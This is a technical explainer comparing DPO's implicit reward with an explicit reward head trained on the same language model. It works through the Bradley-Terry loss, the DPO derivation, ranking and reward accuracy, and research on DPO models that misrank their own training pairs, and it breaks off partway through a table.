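# Comparing DPO's implicit reward with a reward head trained on the same language model

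## Two ways to get a reward from one language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one answer to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. DPO needs neither step, but one can still compute a reward for any answer from the DPO-trained model's probabilities.

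A developer with one pretrained network and one set of preference pairs can therefore get a reward in two ways. One is to add a small output layer to the network and train it to produce scores. The other is to run DPO and derive scores from the resulting model's probabilities. The two methods sometimes rank the same answers differently. Researchers compare them partly to decide which to use and partly to find out why a DPO model ranks some pairs wrongly.

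Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, classifies RLHF and related methods as preference fine-tuning, one of three kinds of training that developers apply after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually comes before it, and both reward models and DPO usually start from the resulting checkpoint.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). A person may choose the preferred answer, as in the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used. It holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers with a label for the one a human preferred. Today another language model more often makes the choice, and some developers don't compare the answers at all. Lambert describes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* how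 the makers of two open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, took preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.

A pair records which answer won and nothing about the size of the win. To get from such records to numerical scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, the formula becomes

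$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

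Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss. A tie costs 0.69. A lead of 2 for the preferred answer costs 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected answer costs 2.13. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training goes on widening the lead on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

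### Adding a reward head

A language model has two parts. The backbone is the pretrained transformer, which turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a hidden vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden vector into a score for each possible next token. A function called softmax then normalises those scores into probabilities.

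To build an explicit reward model, developers keep the backbone and replace the unembedding matrix with a reward head: a single linear layer that outputs one number. They run the prompt and the answer through the backbone together, take the hidden vector $h(x,y)$ at the last token, and multiply it by the head's weights $u$:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y).$$

Practitioners then train the language model and its reward head on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the trainable weights as the whole backbone plus the tiny head, so training an explicit reward model can reshape the hidden vectors until a linear layer suffices to separate good answers from bad. A linear probe, by contrast, keeps the backbone frozen. According to Lambert, practitioners most commonly make a single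 pass through the data, since further passes risk overfitting.

### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the problem that the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF tries to solve. Call the language model a policy, $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every answer. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint from which training started:

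$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference.

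This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. With $Z(x)$ as the normalising constant, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

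$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

RLHF takes a reward and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

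$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term with $Z(x)$ looks fatal, because nobody can sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, both answers in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the network $\pi_\theta$ that is in training standing in for the optimal policy, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

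$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y_l)\big).$$

The quantity that now occupies the place of the score is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

DPO's implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more probable than under the reference model and negative for those it has made less probable.

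As an example of the cancellation, suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, that the reference model gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that $\beta = 1$. Let the true rewards be 0 for A and 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) for B. Then $Z = 0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 4 = 1.6$, and the optimal policy gives each answer probability 0.5. The implicit rewards are $\log(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for A and $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for B. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\log Z = 0.47$, but the gap between them is still 1.39, and a comparison uses only the gap. The optimal policy produces A and B equally often because A's higher probability under the reference model offsets B's higher reward.

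### Which rewards a log-ratio can represent

The implicit reward must be a scaled log-ratio of probabilities that sum to one, while a reward head can output any number. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, in principle, this restriction does not limit the preferences the implicit reward can represent. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between any two answers to a prompt and lead to the same optimal policy. Theorem 1 in their paper states that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and $\beta$ is positive, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some distribution $\pi$.

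For the proof, subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ gives an equivalent reward $r'$, because the two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. By the formula above, $r'$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy for $r$ to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one such reward. Among all the rewards that imply the same preferences, DPO in effect picks the one for which $\exp(r'/\beta)$ averages to one under the reference model.

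The theorem establishes only that "some distribution" gives the required reward. The derivation of the optimal policy assumes what the DPO paper's appendix calls a "general non-parametric policy class", in which any assignment of probabilities to answers is available, but a real transformer can produce only the distributions that some setting of its weights gives. The theorem also doesn't show whether gradient descent on a finite set of pairs will find a good setting, or how the resulting reward will rank answers unlike those in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues listed that last question as open, asking how DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward function. If the reward ranks a pair badly, the theorem rules out the explanation that a log-ratio cannot express the preference, but the particular network or its training could still be the cause.

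### One loss, two parameterisations

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) calls the model with a reward head EXRM and DPO's implicit reward model DPORM. Razin and colleagues call them EX-RM and IM-RM. Both groups treat the two models as closely related. Both models are trained with the same objective, the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between two scores. They differ in their parameterisation, the rule that turns the network's outputs into a score.

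| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $u\cdot h(x,y)$ | $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ |
| Taken from the network | one hidden vector, at the end of the answer | the probability of every token in the answer |
| Output layer | reward head, one row of weights | unembedding matrix, one row per vocabulary token |
| Needed for scoring | the reward model | the policy and its reference model |
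| Before training | arbitrary scores from an untrained head | zero for every answer |
| Can also write answers | no | yes |

The second row deserves a little more detail. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the implicit reward adds up one term per token:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\sum_{k}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x, y_{<k}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})\big],$$

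where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. Each term involves the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to that particular token. The reward head has no such token-specific weights, and whatever it picks up about the wording has to pass through the hidden vector. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses this same sum to score DPO models but leaves out $\beta$. That is harmless for ranking, because multiplying every score by one positive number never changes which is higher.

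The table shows zeros because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so every pair is a tie with a loss of 0.69. The implicit reward measures only how the policy has changed since that point, so it doesn't count any higher probability the reference model already gave to good answers.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy can be used to compare two reward models even if their scores are on different scales. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, explicit or implicit. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The highest attainable accuracy is less clear because human judges disagree with one another. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the RewardBench benchmark in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*,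 note that annotator disagreement caps accuracy at between 60 and 70% on some older preference test sets. An accuracy of 65% may be close to the best attainable on such a set, but it would be poor on pairs of correct and faulty code.

DPO models are also evaluated with a different measure, ranking accuracy, and confusing the two causes problems. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a raw probability as the rejected one. The measure doesn't involve the reference model. Well-known DPO models often score below 60% on it.

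The two measures can disagree on the same pair. Rearranging the terms inside the DPO loss shows how:

$$\text{reward margin} = \beta\,(L_\theta - L_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of $L_\theta$, while reward accuracy depends on whether $L_\theta$ exceeds $L_{\text{ref}}$, meaning that training moved the policy towards the preferred answer relative to the reference model. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical because users receive text from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. Reward accuracy is the natural choice for a comparison with a reward head, because it applies the same test to two quantities trained with the same loss. Ranking accuracy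 is also biased against long answers. Each extra token multiplies in another probability below one, so long answers tend to have low raw probability regardless of quality, and preferred answers are often longer. Dividing the log probability by length removes some of this bias, but Chen and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to sample text from the length-adjusted probabilities.

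The choice of evaluation pairs also matters. Training accuracy measures how well the model fits the pairs it trained on. Held-out accuracy uses unseen pairs from the same source, and out-of-distribution accuracy uses pairs from a different source. Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways the source can change. In a prompt shift, the prompts are different, as when a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to rank summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution, but a different system wrote the answers. Response shift occurs whenever developers use a reward model to train a policy, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

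### A worked pair

In this example with invented numbers, one prompt has a long, careful preferred answer and a short, glib rejected one. The log-probabilities of whole answers are large negative numbers because they sum over many tokens. DPO's $\beta$ is 0.1. The explicit model's hidden vector has only three entries, and its head's weights are (0.5, −1, 2). The backbone produces (1, 0.4, 0.6) for the preferred answer and (0.8, 0.9, 0.5) for the rejected one.

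| | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −42 | −30 | −12 |
| Log-probability, DPO policy | −40 | −33 | −7 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Explicit reward | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

DPO has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. Multiplying these changes by 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and -0.3, a margin of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin corresponds to a 62% chance that a judge picks the preferred answer, and to a loss of 0.47. The head's score is $0.5 - 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.3$ for the preferred answer and $0.4 - 0.9 + 1 = 0.5$ for the rejected answer. Its margin of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance and a loss of 0.37. Both models count as correct on reward accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the margin.

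The DPO policy fails on ranking accuracy because it still gives the rejected answer a log-probability 7 higher than the preferred one, which makes the glib answer about 1,100 times as likely as the careful one. Training reduced this ratio from about 160,000 but did not reverse the order. The implicit reward can be correct even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities had ended at −43 for the preferred answer and −35 for the rejected one, both answers would have lost probability, but the margin would still be positive, at 0.4. Lambert describes this joint decline as a known weakness of DPO.

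If DPO had instead ended at −44 for the preferred answer and −31 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.1, and both measures would rank the pair wrongly. The head, trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, would still score the preferred answer 1.3 and the rejected one 0.5. Perhaps the network lacks the capacity to rank the pair correctly with any setting of its weights, or perhaps a setting that would do so exists and DPO training ended somewhere else. A matched comparison, in which the reward head and DPO start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs, is meant to distinguish these explanations.

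## DPO models that misrank their own training pairs

In May 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that DPO models often fail to give the preferred answer the higher probability, even on pairs from their own training set. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, described it as raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, but a preferred answer can gain on the rejected one and still be less probable. Chen and colleagues blamed the DPO objective for the misranking. The models they tested are now several generations old, but their analysis of the loss applies to any model, and later work builds on it.

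### Ranking accuracies below 60%

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed the probability that more than a dozen open models gave to each answer. Most models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, ranked 46.5% of the test pairs correctly on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) and 42.1% on AlpacaFarm, where several people voted on each pair. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 with no preference training, scored 46.0% and 40.2%. One synthetic dataset was an exception. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 79.6% on it, but GPT-2 also scored 65.9%.

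Scores below 50% arise partly because long answers tend to have lower raw probabilities. When log-probabilities were divided by answer length, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 50.9% on HH-RLHF and 54.3% on AlpacaFarm, still close to guessing. Without that adjustment, DPO training had added less than one percentage point to the supervised checkpoint's score on either dataset.

Zephyr's preference-training recipe uses UltraFeedback, which is neither of those two datasets. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order. A random order is right 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). Zephyr-7B-DPO was right 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% with length normalisation. These figures can't be compared with accuracies on pairs, but they give little sign that DPO had taught the model to rank its training data.

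### The idealised accuracy and the alignment gap

Even perfect training might not produce perfect rankings. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the KL penalty may keep it ranked above the preferred answer at the optimum. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately a perfectly trained policy would rank the pairs.

Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the two answers equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing the optimal policy's probabilities for the two answers then gives

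$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds one. Suppose three of four raters prefer $y_w$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds are 3, and raising them to the power $1/\beta = 10$ gives about 59,000, so the ideal policy shifts the log-ratio by 11 nats. (A nat is a factor of 2.72 in probability.) The ideal policy therefore ranks the pair correctly even if the reference model favours the other response by up to 11 nats. With $\beta = 1$, the same votes give a shift of only 1.1 nats.

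Chen and colleagues evaluated the formula on AlpacaFarm because it records individual votes. They didn't know the $\beta$ behind every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. They call the difference between observed and idealised accuracy the alignment gap.

| Model | Observed | Idealised (min. / median / max.) | Observed, length-normalised | Idealised, length-normalised |
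|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The gaps to the median range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with RLHF, scores as low as the DPO models, so the DPO loss probably isn't the whole explanation.

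The idealised figures without length normalisation deserve some caution because the minimum comes from $\beta = 10$, where even a unanimous vote of four raters produces a shift of only 0.7 nats. (Chen and colleagues replaced a unanimous 100% with 99.9% to keep the formula finite.) Zephyr's supervised checkpoint ranks about 42% of the pairs correctly, so an ideal score of 90% would require it to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats, which is a surprisingly small error for the probability of a whole answer. A large gap is more plausible at $\beta = 0.1$, where a unanimous vote produces a shift of 69 nats.

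Chen and colleagues' proof also assumes an "adequately expressive" model, meaning that some setting of its weights produces the optimal policy. A large alignment gap could therefore come from training that stopped short of the optimal policy or from a network that cannot reach it.

The formula also needs the true proportion of raters who prefer each answer, but most datasets record only a winner. The DPO loss on a pair then keeps falling however large the policy's log-ratio grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that DPO and RLHF then have different optima whenever the best RLHF policy favours the rejected answer. For example, if three of four raters prefer $y_w$, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model favours $y_l$ by 5 nats, the RLHF optimum still favours $y_l$ by 3.9 nats. Some misranked pairs are therefore the correct outcome of the RLHF objective, and counting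 them as training failures would be a mistake.

### What happened during training

It is unclear which pairs published models were trained on, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they searched over values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 and trained for five passes through the data. They trained Llama 2 for one pass with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, because it takes more compute to train.

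They then followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they present in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew, except on pairs that the model went from ranking correctly to misranking. But when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

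Ranking accuracy did not rise substantially until far past that point, when the model was already overfitting. The late rise is slight evidence that the model has the capacity to rank these pairs correctly, because further training produced weights that rank more of them correctly, although the model may simply have memorised them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they ran these experiments on a single dataset.

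### How low the loss must go before a ranking flips

Their Theorem 4.1 explains how the loss can fall so far without changing the order. Let $c$ be the reference model's error on a pair: its log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the preferred one. The error is positive when the reference model favours the rejected answer. Let $m$ be the policy's log-ratio in the right direction, with the rejected answer's log-probability subtracted from the preferred answer's. The DPO loss on the pair is then

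$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big).$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $m \ge 0$. Since the loss falls as $m$ rises, this happens exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model favours the wrong answer by 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times as likely as the right one. The last column gives the factor $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$, which scales the pair's contribution to the gradient.

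| Movement towards the preferred answer | Policy's log-ratio $m$ | Implicit reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | −10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | −6 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| 10 nats | 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model favors the rejected answer by 10 nats. Once training has shifted the policy 4 nats toward the preferred answer, the implicit reward is higher for that answer and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.513, but the policy still makes the rejected answer about 400 times as likely. The policy's order flips only once the loss falls below 0.313. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 50 nats, the loss has to fall below 0.0067, and the gradient weight has already dropped to 0.08 after the first 25 nats. If the reference model instead favors the preferred answer by 10 nats, the policy keeps the correct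 order even if the loss rises from 0.693 to just under 1.313.

The theorem gives the loss at which the ranking of a single pair flips. It doesn't show that gradient descent can't reach that loss, so Chen and colleagues go further than their proof when they call some corrections "virtually impossible". Their training runs provide the missing evidence for the models they trained. At the lowest validation loss, the pairs that the policies ranked correctly tended to be those that the reference model had ranked correctly.

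Later work has concentrated on the shrinking gradient. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call it premature satisfaction, because the gradient on a pair shrinks once the policy does better than the reference model on that pair, even if the policy still ranks it wrongly. Their remedy treats the reference model as neutral on every pair that the reference model misranks. With the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint, data and training settings, ranking accuracy on evaluation pairs was 60.4% with this rule and 55.9% with ordinary DPO. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, make a similar diagnosis and add that DPO can produce large gradients on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

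The gain from 55.9% to 60.4% suggests that part of DPO's misranking comes from the loss, since the network was the same in both runs. About 40% of the pairs remained misranked, and this experiment doesn't show why. Chen and colleagues recommended stronger reference models, but Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model with previous preference training favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

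### Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy to reward accuracy because users read text from the policy alone, but they do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. A more common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's.

To see how ranking accuracy relates to win rate, Chen and colleagues sampled answers to 500 training prompts from successive Pythia 2.8B checkpoints and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's answers. Early in training, the two measures rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even while the test loss was still improving. In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. The two measures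 moved together when the factor was 1.25 or more, which gave the reference model more influence. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

Accuracy is no better a guide to generation quality when the reference model's log-probability is subtracted. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, classified pairs by this log-ratio and found little correlation between accuracy and win rate among policies trained on a fixed dataset. Policies trained on their own fresh answers generated better text but classified fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly.

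### Correct rewards behind wrong rankings

Policies often misrank pairs that their implicit rewards rank correctly. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) examined the UltraFeedback training pairs on which a DPO model's implicit reward favoured the preferred answer. In almost half of them, the policy gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability per token. Because this is a per-token average, the disagreement can't be explained by long answers having low total probability. A policy's ranking accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when its implicit reward is much more accurate, so one can't infer from Chen and colleagues' low scores that DPO's implicit reward is poor.

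The implicit reward also misranks some pairs. A loss above 0.693 means the reward margin is negative, and Chen and colleagues list several such cases among the HH-RLHF pairs with the largest reference errors. In one, a user says they will check a website's reviews of a VPN service. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. After DPO, the average loss over three seeds was 3.05, so the implicit reward must have misranked the pair in at least one of them.

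Chen and colleagues didn't train any model with a reward head, in either the main experiments or the appendices, so their results don't directly test whether the same Pythia backbone has the capacity to rank that pair correctly with a reward head.

Tang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training a separate preference model on the same pairs as their policy and at the same size, 770 million parameters. The preference model reached a training accuracy of roughly 70 to 90% across four tasks, while the accuracy of the policy's log-ratio peaked at about 70%. An 11-billion-parameter model had labelled all the pairs, so disagreement among human raters can't explain the difference. But the policy was trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin over the reference model. The preference model also read both answers together instead of scoring each one alone.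 Either difference might have affected the result. They note that a reward model that scores each answer separately would make the comparison more controlled.

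## What a gap between the two accuracies can show

Suppose someone adds a reward head to the Pythia backbone, trains it on the pairs Chen and colleagues used, and finds that it ranks the VPN pair and similar pairs correctly. It would then be hard to argue that the backbone lacks the information that separates the good answers from the bad ones, because a linear layer would have extracted it from the hidden vectors. DPO's mistakes on the same pairs would need another explanation.

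The inference is sound so far. But a backbone can contain the information needed to rank these pairs correctly even if its policy cannot express that information as a log-ratio. The gap therefore doesn't show that the policy could have ranked the pairs correctly and that training failed to make it do so.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

An implicit reward can rank pairs badly for any of these reasons:

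- The backbone cannot represent the preferences. No setting of its weights produces hidden vectors that distinguish the better answers.
- The log-ratio cannot express the preferences. The backbone can produce the information, but no setting of the policy's weights turns it into token probabilities that give the right order.
- Training does not reach a good fit. Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent ends somewhere else, perhaps because the run was too short or the learning rate too low.
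- Training fits its own pairs, but the resulting reward ranks new pairs badly.

The remedy may be a larger backbone, a reward head in place of the log-ratio, a better training run, or more varied data. Comparing both models' training and held-out accuracy narrows the choice. In the table, "high" means close to the best attainable accuracy.

| Explicit, training | Explicit, held-out | Implicit, training | Implicit, held-out | What the outcome supports |
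|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | high | Neither model has a problem with these pairs |
| high | high | high | low | The implicit reward generalises worse; neither model lacks the capacity to rank the training pairs |
| high | high | low | low | The log-ratio cannot express the preferences, or DPO training stopped short |
| high | low | high | low | Both models memorised their pairs, or the held-out pairs are too unlike them |
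| high | low | low | low | The head may have memorised its pairs, so the backbone remains a suspect |
| low | low | low | low | A weak backbone, noisy labels, or poor training of both models |
| low | low | high | high | The head or its training is at fault |

The comparison is most informative when both models fit the training pairs but only the explicit one does well on new pairs. DPO's fit then shows that some setting of its weights ranks the training pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues assume in their main proof about generalisation that each model can rank every training pair correctly.

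If DPO's training accuracy is low and the head's is high, either the log-ratio can't express the correct rankings or training failed to find them. If further training corrects the misranked pairs, the log-ratio was able to express those rankings. If the pairs remain misranked, the log-ratio may still be able to express the correct rankings, because a different optimiser or learning rate might have succeeded.

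High training accuracy for the reward head is weak evidence without held-out accuracy, because a large network can memorise labels unrelated to quality.

### Both models minimise the same loss

Chen and colleagues blamed the DPO objective for misranked pairs. In a matched comparison, that claim needs care, because the explicit model minimises the same function of its own reward margin. Write $m$ for that margin. For either model, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

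$$-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the same function in both cases. The models differ only in $\nabla m$, the direction in weight space that increases the margin, which depends on the parameterisation.

If the explicit model succeeds and DPO fails, the Bradley-Terry loss alone cannot explain the difference, because both use it. If the objective is at fault, the cause must be the combination of that loss with the log-ratio parameterisation.

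The shrinking gradient helps explain why raw probabilities can order a pair wrongly. But if the implicit reward itself ranks a pair wrongly, the margin $m$ is negative and the pair's gradient weight is above one half. A reward head with the same margin would give the pair the same weight.

The parameterisation also affects how fast the model trains. Razin and colleagues derive how much each reward changes in one step of gradient descent with a frozen backbone. Only the formula for the implicit reward includes a factor of $\beta^2$, which is 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit reward also sums contributions from many tokens, which can offset this factor, and optimisers that rescale gradients cancel part of it. Still, using the same learning rate and number of steps doesn't guarantee that the two models have trained equally far.

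### A head can succeed where the policy cannot

Suppose a prompt has three answers, and the backbone represents each by a single number $\varphi$, equal to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Judges always prefer answer 2 to the other two, as they might if $\varphi$ measured length and they disliked both curt and rambling answers.

Suppose the policy can change log-probabilities only in proportion to $\varphi$, so that its implicit reward is $w\varphi$ plus a constant. The slope $w$ must be positive to rank answer 2 above answer 1 and negative to rank answer 2 above answer 3, so no policy of this kind gets both pairs right. If the two pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest at $w = 0$, which leaves the reference model unchanged and makes each pair a tie with a loss of 0.69.

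Now give a reward head the feature and its square, with weights 4 and −1:

| Answer | $\varphi$ | $\varphi^2$ | Head's score $4\varphi-\varphi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The head ranks both pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31 on each. Doubling its weights lowers the loss to 0.13. The head's reward accuracy is 100%, while the policy's is 50% if ties count half. The feature contains enough information to identify the best answer, but the policy fails because of its limited capacity, which no amount of training would fix.

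In the toy case, the head received $\varphi^2$ and the policy did not. A policy with a log-ratio of $4\varphi-\varphi^2$ would do just as well, and in a real comparison both models can train the backbone to compute the square. The toy case therefore doesn't show that real policies have this limit, only that the head's success doesn't rule it out.

The possibility is somewhat plausible because the two models use different hidden vectors from the same backbone. The head uses $h(x,y)$, which covers the complete answer, but the policy computes the probability of the $k$-th token from $h(x,y_{<k})$, which comes before that token. In the extreme case of a one-token answer, the policy has only the prompt's hidden vector, and the answer affects its own probability only by selecting a row of the unembedding matrix. Finding the information in $h(x,y)$ therefore doesn't show that the policy could use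 it. Nor does a head's failure prove that the backbone is too weak, since the policy uses hidden vectors from throughout the answer.

### Unequal reward and policy classes

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, developed a general theory from examples of this kind. They define a reward class, which contains every reward function the reward model can produce by varying its weights, and a policy class, which contains every policy the policy model can produce in the same way. They first assume exact optimisation, meaning that preference data are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each method finds the best member of its class. Under these assumptions, any difference between the methods must come from capacity.

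They measure the final policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty, so they compare DPO with all of RLHF, including the reinforcement-learning stage.

| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result under exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|
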